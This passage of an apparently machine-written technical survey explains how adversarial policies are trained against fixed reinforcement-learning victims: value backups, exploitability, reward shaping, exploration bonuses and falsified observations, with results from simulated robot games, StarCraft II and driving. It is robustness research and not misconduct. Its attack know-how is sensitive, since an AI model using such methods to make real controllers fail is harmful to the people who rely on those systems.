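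In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (written in 1997), Uther and Veloso (2003) call the minimax value pessimistic and use a single state to show how much a learner can lose by playing the minimax policy. The learner's first move is worth 500, 150 and 375 against the opponent's three moves, and its second is worth 175, 450 and 200. The minimax policy mixes the learner's two moves in the ratio 53 to 47, which guarantees 292. If the opponent plays its three moves 20%, 30% and 50% of the time, the minimax policy earns about 303, while always playing the first move earns 332.5.

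Littman's experiments show the same loss. He tested his players for 100,000 steps against an opponent that moved at random. A Q-learner trained against that opponent won 99.4% of the 11,300 games it finished, while a minimax-Q player with the same training won 99.3% of the 6,500 it finished. The Q-learner therefore won about 1.7 times as many games in the same number of steps.

Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, pitted a nearly perfect equilibrium player against weak trained agents in two small games. The equilibrium player won about 30% of the available winnings in Leduc, a miniature version of poker, and 87% in Liar's Dice. How much a player gives up by playing safe against a weak opponent thus depends heavily on the game.

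**The optimistic backup** assumes that the victim will do whatever helps the attacker most. It comes from Littman (2001), in *Friend-or-Foe Q-Learning in General-Sum Games*. Bab and Brafman (2008), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Common Interest and Fixed Sum Stochastic Games*, use the "friend" version for games in which the players share one goal, and the "foe" version, which is minimax, for games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The assumption makes sense for two partners who have learned to coordinate. It makes little sense for an attacker, as the results for the two-state game show:

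| Backup | $V(X)$ | $V(Y)$ | What the resulting policy earns from X |
|---|---|---|---|
| averaging | 0.79 | 0.9 | 0.79 |
| minimax | 0 | 0 | anything from 0 to 0.79, depending on ties |
| optimistic | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |

The optimistic attacker expects the victim to play $r$ immediately, so it strikes in X and succeeds one time in five. In any game, the minimax value is at most the averaging value, which is at most the optimistic value. An attacker that knows the rules but not the victim can therefore calculate lower and upper limits on what the attack could achieve, although here the limits are 0 and 1, so they are of little use.

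### Learning without a model of the victim

Ordinary Q-learning, which needs only the attacker's own experience, keeps a table of own-action values and moves one entry after each step:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,Q(s,a) + \eta\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right].$$

The rule contains neither $\pi_\nu$ nor $b$. When the attacker strikes in Y, the target is 1 nine times out of ten and 0 otherwise, so the entry settles around 0.9 without the attacker learning that the victim has two actions.

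As Littman explains, Q-learning converges to the correct values if the learner tries every action in every state infinitely often and lowers $\eta$ slowly enough. This guarantee holds against a frozen victim, but *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) points out that convergence is no longer guaranteed when the other player is learning too.

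### Learning the value of joint actions

Claus and Boutilier call a player that ignores the other's actions an independent learner, and one that keeps track of them a joint-action learner. The joint-action version of Q-learning is

$$Q(s,a,b) \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,Q(s,a,b) + \eta\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} \sum_{b'} \pi_\nu(b' \mid s')\, Q(s',a',b')\right].$$

To apply it, the attacker must see which action the victim took and know or estimate $\pi_\nu$. Uther and Veloso count how often the opponent has chosen each action in each state and use the frequencies as their estimate. Gallego and colleagues begin the counts with a few imaginary observations, which keeps early estimates from being extreme. If an attacker starts with one imaginary observation of each action and then sees nine $r$'s and one $l$ in Y, it estimates the probability of $r$ there as 10/12, or about 0.83. The harm done by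 errors in the estimate depends on how the attacker gets its information about the victim.

Against a frozen victim, the extra bookkeeping lets the attacker estimate the value of actions it has not tried. Both players move at the same time, so the victim's choice does not depend on the attacker's, and every visit to a state gives the attacker information about $\pi_\nu$ there, whatever the attacker did. Suppose the attacker waits in X a hundred times and sees the victim play $r$ twenty times. If it also knows that a strike against $r$ gives a reward of 1, it can conclude that striking in X is worth about 0.2 without having struck there, whereas an ordinary Q-learner would learn nothing about striking in X from the same visits.

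Published comparisons give little evidence of how much this matters in practice. Claus and Boutilier had pairs of learners play a game in which both receive 10 if their choices match and 0 otherwise. Averaged over 100 trials, joint-action learners coordinated only somewhat faster than independent learners. This did not surprise them, since a joint-action learner averages its table over its beliefs about the other player's choice before choosing, and so gets nearly the same numbers that an independent learner estimates directly.

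Uther and Veloso found a larger benefit in soccer on a hexagonal grid. Q-learning was slightly quicker at the start, but their opponent-modelling learner ended up playing better than both Q-learning and minimax-Q. Their explanation is that counts of an opponent's moves react to a change in its behaviour much faster than Q-values do. A frozen victim's behaviour doesn't change, so this explanation gives no reason to expect the same gain against one.

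Uther and Veloso's study did expose a practical weakness of minimax-Q. To fill in its table, the learner has to see every combination of the two players' actions, but it controls only its own. If the table starts at zero, the algorithm treats an untried reply as a perfect defence. Even after scoring a goal, the learner may value the position before it at zero until it has seen every possible reply fail. Uther and Veloso had to patch the algorithm by treating an untried entry as equal to the lowest value already observed for the same move. With averaging, an action the victim never takes has weight zero, so its entry does not affect the result.

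With $m$ attacker actions and $n$ victim actions, the joint-action table needs $mn$ entries per state instead of $m$. No table is possible for a humanoid robot whose actions are continuous forces on its joints, so the attacker would have to average a learned function over the victim's continuous actions.

### Reusing data against another victim

A recorded step that includes the victim's action, $(s,a,b,r,s')$, is a sample of the game's rewards and transitions, which do not depend on the victim's policy once the state and both actions are fixed. It therefore remains valid for any other victim in the same game. If the record omits $b$, the data also depend on the old victim's policy, and the attacker cannot remove that dependence.

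Suppose a second victim plays $r$ with probability 0.6 in X and 0.1 in Y. An attacker that learned only own-action values against the first victim would wait in X and strike in Y. This policy now earns about 0.08. An attacker with joint-action records and the new probabilities can redo the calculation without playing any new games. Striking in X is worth 0.6 and waiting is worth $0.9\,(0.4 \times 0.1 + 0.6 \times 0.6) = 0.36$, so it should strike at once.

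Only the recorded transitions carry over to the second victim, though. The old values $Q(s,a,b)$ include the return from later states, where the first victim was still playing, so the attacker must recompute them. The records may also lack data on actions the first victim never took and on states the game never reached with that victim. The attacker still needs the second victim's policy, which it must either obtain or estimate from new observations.

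### Policy gradients

Many attackers learn no Q-function. Gleave and colleagues trained theirs with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method. Such methods represent the attacker's policy as $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, usually a neural network with parameters $\theta$, and change $\theta$ in the direction that increases the expected return.

Let $\tau$ be an episode and $G(\tau)$ its discounted return. The expected return is $J(\theta) = \sum_\tau P_\theta(\tau)\, G(\tau)$, where $P_\theta(\tau)$ is the probability of the episode. This probability is the product of the probability of the starting state and, at each step, the probabilities of the attacker's action, the victim's action and the next state.

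Because $\nabla_\theta P_\theta = P_\theta \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta$, the gradient of $J$ is the expected value of $G(\tau)\, \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(\tau)$. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and only the attacker's own terms in that sum depend on $\theta$. The derivatives of all the others are zero:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\,G(\tau) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right].$$

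The victim's probabilities and the rules of the game no longer appear inside the brackets, so the attacker can calculate everything there from its own policy and rewards. The victim's probabilities and the rules still determine which episodes occur, so the attacker has to play against the victim to obtain its samples.

We can check this using state Y alone. If the attacker strikes there with probability $p$, its expected reward is $0.9p$, so the true gradient with respect to $p$ is 0.9. At $p = 0.5$, the derivative of $\log p$ is 2, so each successful strike contributes 2 to the estimate and every other outcome contributes 0. Strikes succeed in $0.5 \times 0.9 = 45\%$ of visits, so the estimate averages $0.45 \times 2 = 0.9$, which matches the true gradient.

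The argument requires the victim's policy to be fixed. If the victim adapted to the attacker, its action probabilities would depend on $\theta$ too, and their derivatives would no longer vanish. The attacker also needs the victim's probabilities to reuse episodes it played against an earlier victim, because it must weight each episode by how much more or less likely the new victim would have been than the earlier one to take the recorded actions.

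Value functions still help with training. A single episode's return is a noisy guide to which actions were good, so PPO learns an estimate of $V(s)$ and compares outcomes with it to reduce the noise. In the attacks by Gleave and colleagues, the only reward comes at the end, so this estimate is in effect the attacker's forecast of whether it will win.

### Exploitability

In the two-state game, a best response earns 0.79 against this victim, while the minimax value is 0. If the game is zero-sum, the difference between the two numbers is the victim's exploitability:

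$$\text{Expl}(\pi_\nu) = \max_{\pi_\alpha} U_\alpha(\pi_\alpha, \pi_\nu) - v_\alpha,$$

where $v_\alpha$ is the minimax value of the game for the attacker. It measures how much the victim gives away compared with perfect play. In the two-state game, always playing $l$ has exploitability 0.

Other papers define "exploitability" differently. Timbers and colleagues use this gap for a single player but reserve the word "exploitability" for its average over both players. Liu and colleagues define a one-sided version as the best return an attacker can achieve, which omits the value of the game. For victims in the same role in the same game, the two one-sided definitions differ by a constant, so they rank the victims identically.

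The value of the game is often unknown, which makes the gap hard to calculate even when the best response is known. If the victim can play both roles, as a Go program can, we can avoid this problem by attacking it in each role and adding the attacker's two best returns. In a zero-sum game, the values of the two roles cancel, so the total is the sum of the two gaps. The victim in the runner's game plays only one role, so the attacker's 86% win rate shows how badly the runner can do, but not how far that is from the best possible runner.

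Finding a true best response is usually out of reach as well. A trained attacker $\hat\pi_\alpha$ is just one of the policies over which the definition takes its maximum, so

$$U_\alpha(\hat\pi_\alpha, \pi_\nu) - v_\alpha \le \text{Expl}(\pi_\nu).$$

The two sides are equal only if training found a best response. If the attacker in the two-state game stopped exploring before it ever reached Y, the estimate of how much the victim gives away would be 0.2 instead of the true 0.79. Timbers and colleagues measured a similar shortfall in two-player Texas hold'em against a player that always calls. Their learned attacker won 1.61 big blinds per game, summed over both seats, but the exact best response wins 2.33.

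A successful attack is therefore evidence of a weakness, but a failed one may only mean that the attacker trained badly. The lower bound applies to the attacker's true expected return, which experimenters have to estimate from a finite number of games. Over 1,000 games, an 86% win rate has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points. Choosing the best of several trained attackers and reporting its score from the same games used to choose it would also bias the estimate upward.

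Exploitability also does not measure how hard a weakness is to find. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play with a program that always resigns. Both are maximally exploitable because they lose every game to a best response. To distinguish them, Timbers and colleagues suggest also recording how much training an attacker needs before it starts to win.

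## What the attacker is rewarded for

The victim's policy determines the attacker's transition probabilities $T_\alpha$, but whoever trains the attacker chooses its reward. The attacker's $Q^*$ depends on both, so two attackers with different rewards can have different value functions and best responses against the same victim. Researchers have tested most of the published rewards in the same few simulated robot games, which makes some comparison possible.

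### Rewarding only the result

Gleave and colleagues gave the attacker a positive reward at the end of each game for a win and a negative reward for a loss or a tie. If these rewards are +1 and −1 and there is no discounting, the value of a state is twice the probability of winning from it, minus one, so the best response is the policy that wins most often.

Discounting can make the attacker prefer an attack that wins less often but sooner. Suppose a win gives a reward of 1 and a loss gives −1, both at the end of the game. One attack wins 60% of its games, which last 100 steps each, and another wins 70% of its games, which last 200 steps each. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the first is worth $0.99^{100} \times (0.6 - 0.4) \approx 0.073$ at the start of the game, and the second is worth $0.99^{200} \times (0.7 - 0.3) \approx 0.054$.

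For each victim, Gleave and colleagues trained five attackers and tested the best of them over 1,000 games. In the runner's game, You Shall Not Pass, the attacker had the 86% win rate mentioned earlier, compared with 47% for a normal blocker. (Elsewhere the paper gives 87% and 48%.) In Kick and Defend, a penalty shoot-out, the attacker plays the goalkeeper. It also never stands up, and it beats the typical victim more often than normal opponents do.

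The results in sumo wrestling were weaker. A wrestler that falls over loses, so the attacker cannot lie down. It learned to kneel in the middle of the ring instead. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but against two other victims the attacker won only 62% and 45% of games, less than the best normal opponents did.

Even the 88% depends on what counts as a win. Under the game's original rules, a match was a tie if a wrestler fell before its opponent touched it. Gleave and colleagues counted such a fall as a loss, so that attacks without contact could succeed. The victims came from the game's original designers and presumably trained under the original rules.

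### Why the runner falls

The win rate doesn't show how the attacker wins. The victims may fail against any opponent that behaves strangely. To test this, Gleave and colleagues used an opponent that moved at random and another that applied no force. Both won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and in sumo, so strange behaviour is not enough to win those games. In Kick and Defend they won 30% to 50%. The kicker evidently misses often even when the goalkeeper is limp, so the attacker may owe a good part of its success in that game to those misses rather than to an attack.

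Gleave and colleagues built a "masked" runner, which always receives the same typical starting position in place of the opponent's real position. The masked runner beat the attacker in 99% of games, even though the attacker's body was just as much of an obstacle as before. The normal runner must therefore lose because of what it observes, not because the attacker gets in its way. Against a normal blocker, masking hurts the runner, as one would expect. The blocker wins 78% of games against the masked runner and 47% against the normal one.

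Gleave and colleagues also recorded the outputs of the 128 hidden units in the victim's network for 20,000 steps against each opponent. They fitted a mixture of 20 Gaussian distributions to the outputs recorded against one normal opponent. Under this model, the outputs recorded against the attacker were the least likely, and those recorded against the random opponent were only slightly more likely.

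This shows that the attacker makes the victim's network produce unusual outputs, but not that those outputs cause the falls. The random opponent makes the network produce outputs almost as unlikely, yet it hardly ever wins. In sumo between humanoids, even other normal opponents led to outputs as unlikely as those from random play. The attacker seems to find particular observations to which the victim reacts badly, and the likelihood measure cannot distinguish these from unfamiliar observations that do no harm.

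The attacker controls the part of the victim's observation that gives the attacker's joint positions, which is 24 numbers for a humanoid and 15 for a four-legged "ant". The attack works much less well in sumo between ants than between humanoids, which supports the idea that controlling more numbers gives the attacker more ways to mislead the victim. But an ant is also harder to topple than a biped, and this experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

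### Extra rewards and the best attack

A reward that depends only on the result gives the attacker little to learn from at first. Random play wins fewer than one game in a hundred in You Shall Not Pass, so an attacker that starts out playing almost randomly rarely receives a positive reward. Later researchers therefore added rewards during the game, but the attacker may learn to collect these instead of making the victim fail.

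One kind of extra reward avoids this danger. Choose any function $\Phi(s)$ that gives each state a number and is zero once the game is over. At every step, add $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward. Over a game of $N$ steps, the additions come to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^t\left[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^N \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0) = -\Phi(s_0).$$

The attacker gains each state's number on entering the state and loses it on leaving, so every number except the first cancels. The remaining $-\Phi(s_0)$ is the same for every policy. The same argument from any later state shows that $Q^*(s,a)$ falls by $\Phi(s)$ for every action, so the ranking of actions stays the same. This method is called potential-based shaping.

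In the two-state game from the previous section, the best response waits in X until the game reaches Y and then strikes. With $\Phi(Y) = 0.5$ and $\Phi(X) = 0$, the attacker now receives $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$ as soon as it reaches Y and loses 0.5 when it acts there. It therefore gets a sign that waiting was useful before it has struck in Y. The values of waiting and striking in X remain 0.79 and 0.2.

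Other additions to the reward can change the attacker's best response. Suppose the reward includes a fixed penalty for every step, to discourage long games. If the penalty is below about 0.54, waiting in X is still best. Above that, the attacker strikes at once to avoid further penalties, and its chance of success falls to 0.2, even though the penalty was meant to help improve it.

Suppose the attacker maximises $J + \tau J_I$, where $J$ is its true objective, $J_I$ is the expected total bonus and $\tau$ is the bonus's weight. If the expected total bonuses of any two policies differ by at most $B$, the resulting policy falls short of the best possible $J$ by at most $\tau B$, because if it fell further short, the true best response would have a higher sum. Reducing $\tau$ to zero during training therefore removes the distortion caused by the bonus, provided the attacker keeps learning well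 enough to use the corrected objective.

### Paying for changes in the victim's actions

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Policy Training against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added a term to PPO's objective that concerns the victim's reactions:

$$J_{\text{PPO}}(\theta) + \lambda L(\theta).$$

The term $L(\theta)$ compares the victim's observation and action under the attacker's current policy with those that would follow under new parameters $\theta$. It is meant to make the victim act differently. Computing it requires predicting the victim's actions, so Wu and colleagues train a model to imitate the victim.

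*Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* uses the same kind of bonus, $\Delta b - \Delta o$, where $\Delta b$ is the distance between the victim's predicted and actual next action, and $\Delta o$ is the corresponding distance for its observation. The attacker's bonus is largest when a small change in the victim's observation produces a large change in its action.

This can change the best attack, because the attacker earns a bonus even when the victim switches from one good action to another and suffers no harm. *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* reduces the problem by giving the bonus only in "critical" states, where a wrong action would do the victim serious harm. A separate network learns to identify these states. Forcing random actions on the runner in critical states raised its failure rate from 52% to 79%, compared with 57% when the states were chosen at random.

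Further training with this bonus raised the success rates of three attacks by 3 to 8 percentage points in all six games tested. The published comparison doesn't include attackers given the same amount of further training without the bonus, so the extra training itself may account for some of the gain.

There is little evidence that Wu and colleagues' method raises the win rate. They claim that it makes training vary less and depend less on the starting state. In *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2023) cite a 60% success rate for the method in You Shall Not Pass. They got 59% themselves with the simple win-or-lose reward and call the improvement marginal.

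### Paying for exploration

Zheng and colleagues think the main difficulty is exploration. PPO normally explores by adding random noise to the attacker's actions, and they argue that this finds only the obvious weaknesses. Their method, IMAP, gives the attacker one of four bonuses:

- for visiting many different states with its current policy;
- for reaching states that none of its earlier versions visited often;
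- for drawing the victim towards a chosen bad state, in practice the victim's own starting position;
- for acting differently from its earlier versions.

The first two require an estimate of how rare a state is. IMAP measures the distance from the state to its neighbours among the recorded states, and treats an isolated state as rare.

The second bonus worked best on average. It raised the success rate from 59.64% with the simple reward to 83.91% in You Shall Not Pass, and from 47.02% to 56.96% in Kick and Defend. The attacker in You Shall Not Pass also behaved differently, moving to intercept the runner as a normal blocker would.

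In these two-player games, the bonus is a weighted sum of novelty in the attacker's states and novelty in the victim's. The success rate fell back to about 60% when only the attacker's states were weighted, but stayed high when only the victim's were. So the gain seems to come from pushing the victim into new situations, although the paper's text attributes it to the attacker's own states.

None of the four bonuses has the form $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, so each can distort the attack. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this and adjust the bonus's weight during training:

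$$\tau_k = \frac{1}{1+\lambda_k}, \qquad \lambda_{k+1} = \lambda_k - \eta\left[J(\pi_{k+1}) - J(\pi_k)\right].$$

Here $J$ is minus the probability that the victim succeeds, $\eta$ is a step size, and $\lambda$ starts at zero and cannot go below it. If an update makes the attack worse, $\lambda$ rises and the weight on the bonus falls. With $\eta = 10$, a drop of ten percentage points from the attacker's best result so far halves the weight.

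But $\lambda_k$ is always $\eta$ times the gap between the current result and the best so far, so once the attack recovers its best result, $\lambda_k$ is back at zero and the bonus has its full weight again. The rule doesn't make the bonus disappear by the end of training, so it doesn't guarantee that the final policy is a best response.

In Zheng and colleagues' other experiments, where the attacker disturbs a single robot's observations, the adjustment sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. It improved the best result in four of nine tasks. In a maze with four rooms, the victim scored 0.91 without an attack and 0.74 against an attacker with the starting-position bonus, which evidently distracted the attacker. The adjustment reduced the victim's score to 0.22. In a walking task, the same bonus at full weight cut the victim's score from 0.95 to −0.04, while the best attack with the adjustment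 cut it only to 0.80.

### Making the victim fail and winning

In You Shall Not Pass, the blocker wins exactly when the runner fails. In a game with ties, the victim can fail to win without the attacker winning. Gleave and colleagues penalize the attacker for a tie, while Zheng and colleagues' objective counts any outcome short of the victim's success as a full success for the attacker. An attacker trained on the second objective could learn to stall rather than win.

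The difference matters more in general-sum games. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games*, criticise the earlier attack for relying on the zero-sum assumption. They train the attacker to raise its own expected return and lower the victim's at the same time:

$$\max_{\pi_\alpha}\; U_\alpha(\pi_\alpha, \pi_\nu) - U_\nu(\pi_\alpha, \pi_\nu).$$

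In a zero-sum game, $U_\nu = -U_\alpha$, so this is twice the attacker's own return, and the best response doesn't change.

The game Chicken, from the first section, shows what happens otherwise. Suppose the victim always stays on course. If the attacker also stays, both get 0. If the attacker leaves, it gets 2 and the victim gets 7.

| What the attacker maximises | Value of staying | Value of leaving | Best response |
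|---|---|---|---|
| its own payoff | 0 | 2 | leave |
| minus the victim's payoff | 0 | −7 | stay |
| its own payoff minus the victim's | 0 | −5 | stay |
| four times its own payoff minus the victim's | 0 | 1 | leave |

Maximising the difference between the payoffs leads to a crash here, just as aiming only to hurt the victim does, but the last row shows that this result depends on the units of the rewards. Multiplying all of one player's rewards by four does not change what that player wants, yet it changes which attack Guo and colleagues' objective favours. Anyone using the objective in a general-sum game has to decide how much payoff the attacker should give up to lower the victim's payoff by a given amount.

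Guo and colleagues report that their method significantly improves on the earlier attack. *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* reran both in You Shall Not Pass and found success rates of 74% for the new method and 51% for the earlier one. If the rewards in that rerun were zero-sum, the two objectives have the same optimum, and the gap reflects how well each attack was trained. Better training is useful to an attacker, but the gap would not show whether the new objective is better.

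### When the attacker doesn't know the victim's reward

Subtracting the victim's reward requires knowing it. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* assumes this reward is private, so the attacker's designer lists ways the victim could fail. For example, a self-driving car might crash, arrive too late or drive against the traffic. The designer gives each of these failure paths $j$ a reward $R_j$ and a weight $w_j$, and the attacker receives $\sum_j w_j R_j$.

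For any fixed attacker policy, the Q-function is then the same weighted sum of the separate Q-functions, $Q^{\pi_\alpha} = \sum_j w_j Q_j^{\pi_\alpha}$, because the Bellman expectation equation is linear in the reward. The optimality equation contains a maximum, so the best responses do not combine this way. For example, an attacker that causes an early crash ends the drive and cannot also delay it. The weights therefore determine which failure the attacker pursues, and the designer sets them by hand for each task.

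The attackers in this work are bystanders with no direct part in the victim's task, and they often can't see enough to compute the reward at each step. A recurrent network estimates the reward from what they do see. It is trained to make its estimates over a game add up to a final score, which is high if the victim failed and zero if it succeeded. If they added up exactly and there were no discounting, every policy would have the same return as if the attacker received the whole score at the end.

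On four maps of the video game StarCraft II, the attackers cut the victims' win rate from at least 95% to at most 10%. In driving simulations, the victims' success rate fell from 100% to 12% on a highway and from 72% to 28% at an intersection. On a StarCraft map with eight soldiers per side, the new reward lowered the victims' win rate by 80% on average, while a reward of the older type lowered it by 20%. On a harder map, both rewards lowered it by 90%.

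It is hard to tell whether the driving results reveal flaws in the victim. Three attacking cars shared the intersection with one victim. If a crash counts as success, the attackers could win by driving into the victim, and even a perfect driver might not escape. A driving version of the masked-victim test would help show whether the victims made avoidable mistakes.

*Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* uses a language model, GPT-4o, to design the attacker's reward. GPT-4o receives a description of the game and writes four reward functions as code. An attacker trains briefly on each, and GPT-4o picks the best from the training records. The next round starts from that function. After four rounds, the attacker trains fully on the selected function.

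The main part of the reward for You Shall Not Pass has almost the form $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, where $\Phi$ is larger when the blocker stands upright and is in the runner's path. The terms don't cancel exactly over an episode, because the code uses the same position of the runner in both and doesn't set $\Phi$ to zero at the end. The code also changes the weight on standing as the attacker's win rate rises. Even exact shaping would influence which of several good attacks the learner finds first. This version steers the learner towards standing and blocking, and away from the posture on the ground that Gleave and colleagues' attacker learned.

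Other parts of the reward could change the optimum, though probably not by much. A penalty for effort subtracts at most about 1.1 points over a 500-step game if the blocker's joints have the same limits as the sumo wrestler's, while a win scores 21 points more than a loss.

The code also subtracts a small multiple of the victim's reward, so this attacker needs that reward to work. The rewards GPT-4o wrote for sumo and for Kick and Defend also depend on the victim's reward.

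### How much the newer rewards gain

You Shall Not Pass is the one game with a figure for every method except the failure paths:

| Attacker's reward | Success rate | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| win or lose | 86% | Gleave and colleagues |
| win or lose | 59.64% | Zheng and colleagues |
| win or lose | 51% | *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* |
| with changes in the victim's actions | 60% | Wu and colleagues, as cited by Zheng and colleagues |
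| own return minus the victim's | 74% | *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* |
| with exploration bonus | 83.91% | Zheng and colleagues |
| written by GPT-4o | 80% | *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* |
| written by GPT-4o, with critical states | 85% | *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* |

The three measurements of the win-or-lose reward differ by 35 percentage points, more than any improvement in the table. This may be partly because Gleave and colleagues report the best of five attackers. Differences in software or training length could also matter.

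Comparisons within one paper are safer, and the newer rewards do better in those. However, GPT-4o's rewards had an additional advantage because they came from a search over 16 candidates, while each older method had a single fixed reward. None of the newer attacks exceeds the 86% that Gleave and colleagues first reported for the simplest reward, so the main argument for the newer rewards is that they may produce a strong attack more reliably.

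## Attackers that alter what the victim sees or does

The attackers described so far act inside the game, with a body, a car or stones of their own. Other attackers take no part in the game but slightly change either the observation that reaches the victim or the action it sends out. If an attacker shifts a car's GPS reading, for example, the car steers as if it were somewhere else. The victim's policy is still fixed, so the attacker's problem is again an MDP.

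### False observations

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, call their model of this attack the state-adversarial MDP. It adds one thing to the victim's ordinary MDP, a set $B(s)$ of observations that the attacker may show the victim in state $s$. In the robot experiments below, $B(s)$ contains every observation in which no number differs from its true value by more than a fixed budget $\varepsilon$. Each step then has three parts:

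1. The attacker sees the true state $s$ and chooses an observation $\hat s$ from $B(s)$.
2. The victim sees only $\hat s$ and draws its action $b$ from $\pi_\nu(\cdot \mid \hat s)$.
3. The world moves from the true state $s$ to $s'$ with probability $T(s' \mid s,b)$, and the victim receives $R_\nu(s,b,s')$.

Let $\pi_\alpha(s)$ be the observation the attacker shows in state $s$. The victim's value under this attack satisfies

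$$V_\nu^{\pi_\alpha}(s) = \sum_b \pi_\nu(b \mid \pi_\alpha(s)) \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,b)\left[R_\nu(s,b,s') + \gamma V_\nu^{\pi_\alpha}(s')\right].$$

This is the ordinary expectation equation for a victim that takes action $b$ in state $s$ with probability $\pi_\nu(b \mid \pi_\alpha(s))$. The attacker can therefore only make the victim behave in $s$ as it would after some observation in $B(s)$. If none of those observations leads the victim to brake, the attacker cannot make it brake in $s$.

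For the worst permitted attack, the attacker picks the most harmful observation in every state:

$$V_\nu^{\min}(s) = \min_{\hat s \in B(s)} \sum_b \pi_\nu(b \mid \hat s) \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,b)\left[R_\nu(s,b,s') + \gamma V_\nu^{\min}(s')\right].$$

Zhang and colleagues prove that the right-hand side is a $\gamma$-contraction, so repeated sweeps converge to $V_\nu^{\min}$ from any starting table, as in value iteration. Each sweep has to try every permitted observation in every state, so this works only for small problems.

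The attacker's own MDP has the observations as its actions and the negative of the victim's reward as its reward:

$$T_\alpha(s' \mid s,\hat s) = \sum_b \pi_\nu(b \mid \hat s)\,T(s' \mid s,b), \qquad r_\alpha(s,\hat s) = -\sum_b \pi_\nu(b \mid \hat s) \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,b)\,R_\nu(s,b,s').$$

Zhang and colleagues define the reward for each next state, with the correct Bayes weights. The attacker's optimal value is $-V_\nu^{\min}(s)$. The attacker's problem is an ordinary MDP, so if it is finite, there is a single deterministic attack that does the most possible harm from every state.

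### Why the victim's own problem is harder

A victim preparing for such attacks has no similar guarantee. Zhang and colleagues show this with three states arranged in a circle. In each state, the victim can stay or move to the next one. It earns 1 each time it leaves $S_1$ or stays in $S_2$ or $S_3$, and 0 otherwise. The attacker can show the victim any state in place of the true one, and $\gamma = 0.99$.

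| Victim's policy | Worst-case value from $S_1$ | from $S_2$ | from $S_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| move in $S_1$, stay in $S_2$ and $S_3$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| always move | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| toss a coin | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Without an attack, the first policy earns 100 from every state. The attacker ruins it by showing $S_2$ when the victim is in $S_1$, and $S_1$ everywhere else, so the victim always makes the wrong choice. The same attack works on any deterministic policy that stays after one observation and moves after another. The coin-tossing victim loses nothing, because its behaviour doesn't depend on what it sees.

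No policy in this game is best from every state. To earn 100 from $S_2$, the victim must always stay, even when it sees $S_1$, because the attacker could show it $S_1$ at any time. But a victim that always stays earns nothing from $S_1$, where one that tosses a coin earns 50. Zhang and colleagues conclude that an optimal stationary Markov policy may not exist, where "optimal" means best from every state. A designer who knows the starting distribution can still rank the policies. For example, if the game starts in each state equally often, always staying earns 67 on average and tossing a coin earns 50.

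The attacker has the easier problem because it sees the true state and the victim does not. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) point out in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* that this is still true when the attacker's policy is fixed and the victim is learning. A victim that trains against a fixed rule for falsifying its observations faces a partially observable problem, since several true states may produce the same observation, whereas a runner that trained against a fixed blocker would face an ordinary MDP.

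Their example is a grid with a target and some traps, in which the attacker may report any cell next to the true one. The attacker makes the victim hit a trap repeatedly, even though the victim follows an optimal policy. That policy is stored in a table, so the weakness does not come from errors in a neural network. When the attack was held fixed, a planning program found a policy with eight internal memory states that avoids nearly all the harm.

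A victim is safe if the permitted observations hardly change its action probabilities. Zhang and colleagues' 2020 paper shows that an attack can lower the victim's value by at most

$$2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] r_{\max} \times (\text{largest change in the victim's action probabilities}),$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward and the change is half the sum of the absolute differences, as before. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the factor in front is about 19,800 $r_{\max}$. The values of two policies can never differ by more than 200 $r_{\max}$, so the bound says something new only if the probabilities change by less than about one percentage point.

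### The victim's critic and the attacker's Q-function

Some training methods produce a critic, a learned estimate of the victim's own Q-function $Q_\nu(s,b)$. An attacker that obtains it can look for the observation that leads to the worst action:

$$\hat s = \arg\min_{\hat s \in B(s)} \sum_b \pi_\nu(b \mid \hat s)\,Q_\nu(s,b).$$

But $Q_\nu$ assumes that from the next step on the victim sees the truth. The attacker intends to go on attacking, so it needs a critic that takes this into account:

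$$Q_\nu^{\min}(s,b) = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,b)\left[R_\nu(s,b,s') + \gamma V_\nu^{\min}(s')\right].$$

The attacker's own Q-function follows from it:

$$Q_\alpha^*(s,\hat s) = -\sum_b \pi_\nu(b \mid \hat s)\,Q_\nu^{\min}(s,b).$$

An attacker that puts $Q_\nu$ in place of $Q_\nu^{\min}$ chooses each false observation as if it were the last.

Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, use a small game to show what can go wrong. The victim first goes left or right, then chooses between two rewards. The numbers here are invented but meet the paper's conditions. The rewards are 10 and 0 on the left, and 6 and 5 on the right. The victim goes left half the time, and on either side it picks the larger reward with probability 0.9. The attacker can shift the victim's probabilities by up to 0.4 at the first choice and up to 0.8 at the second. Rewards are not discounted.

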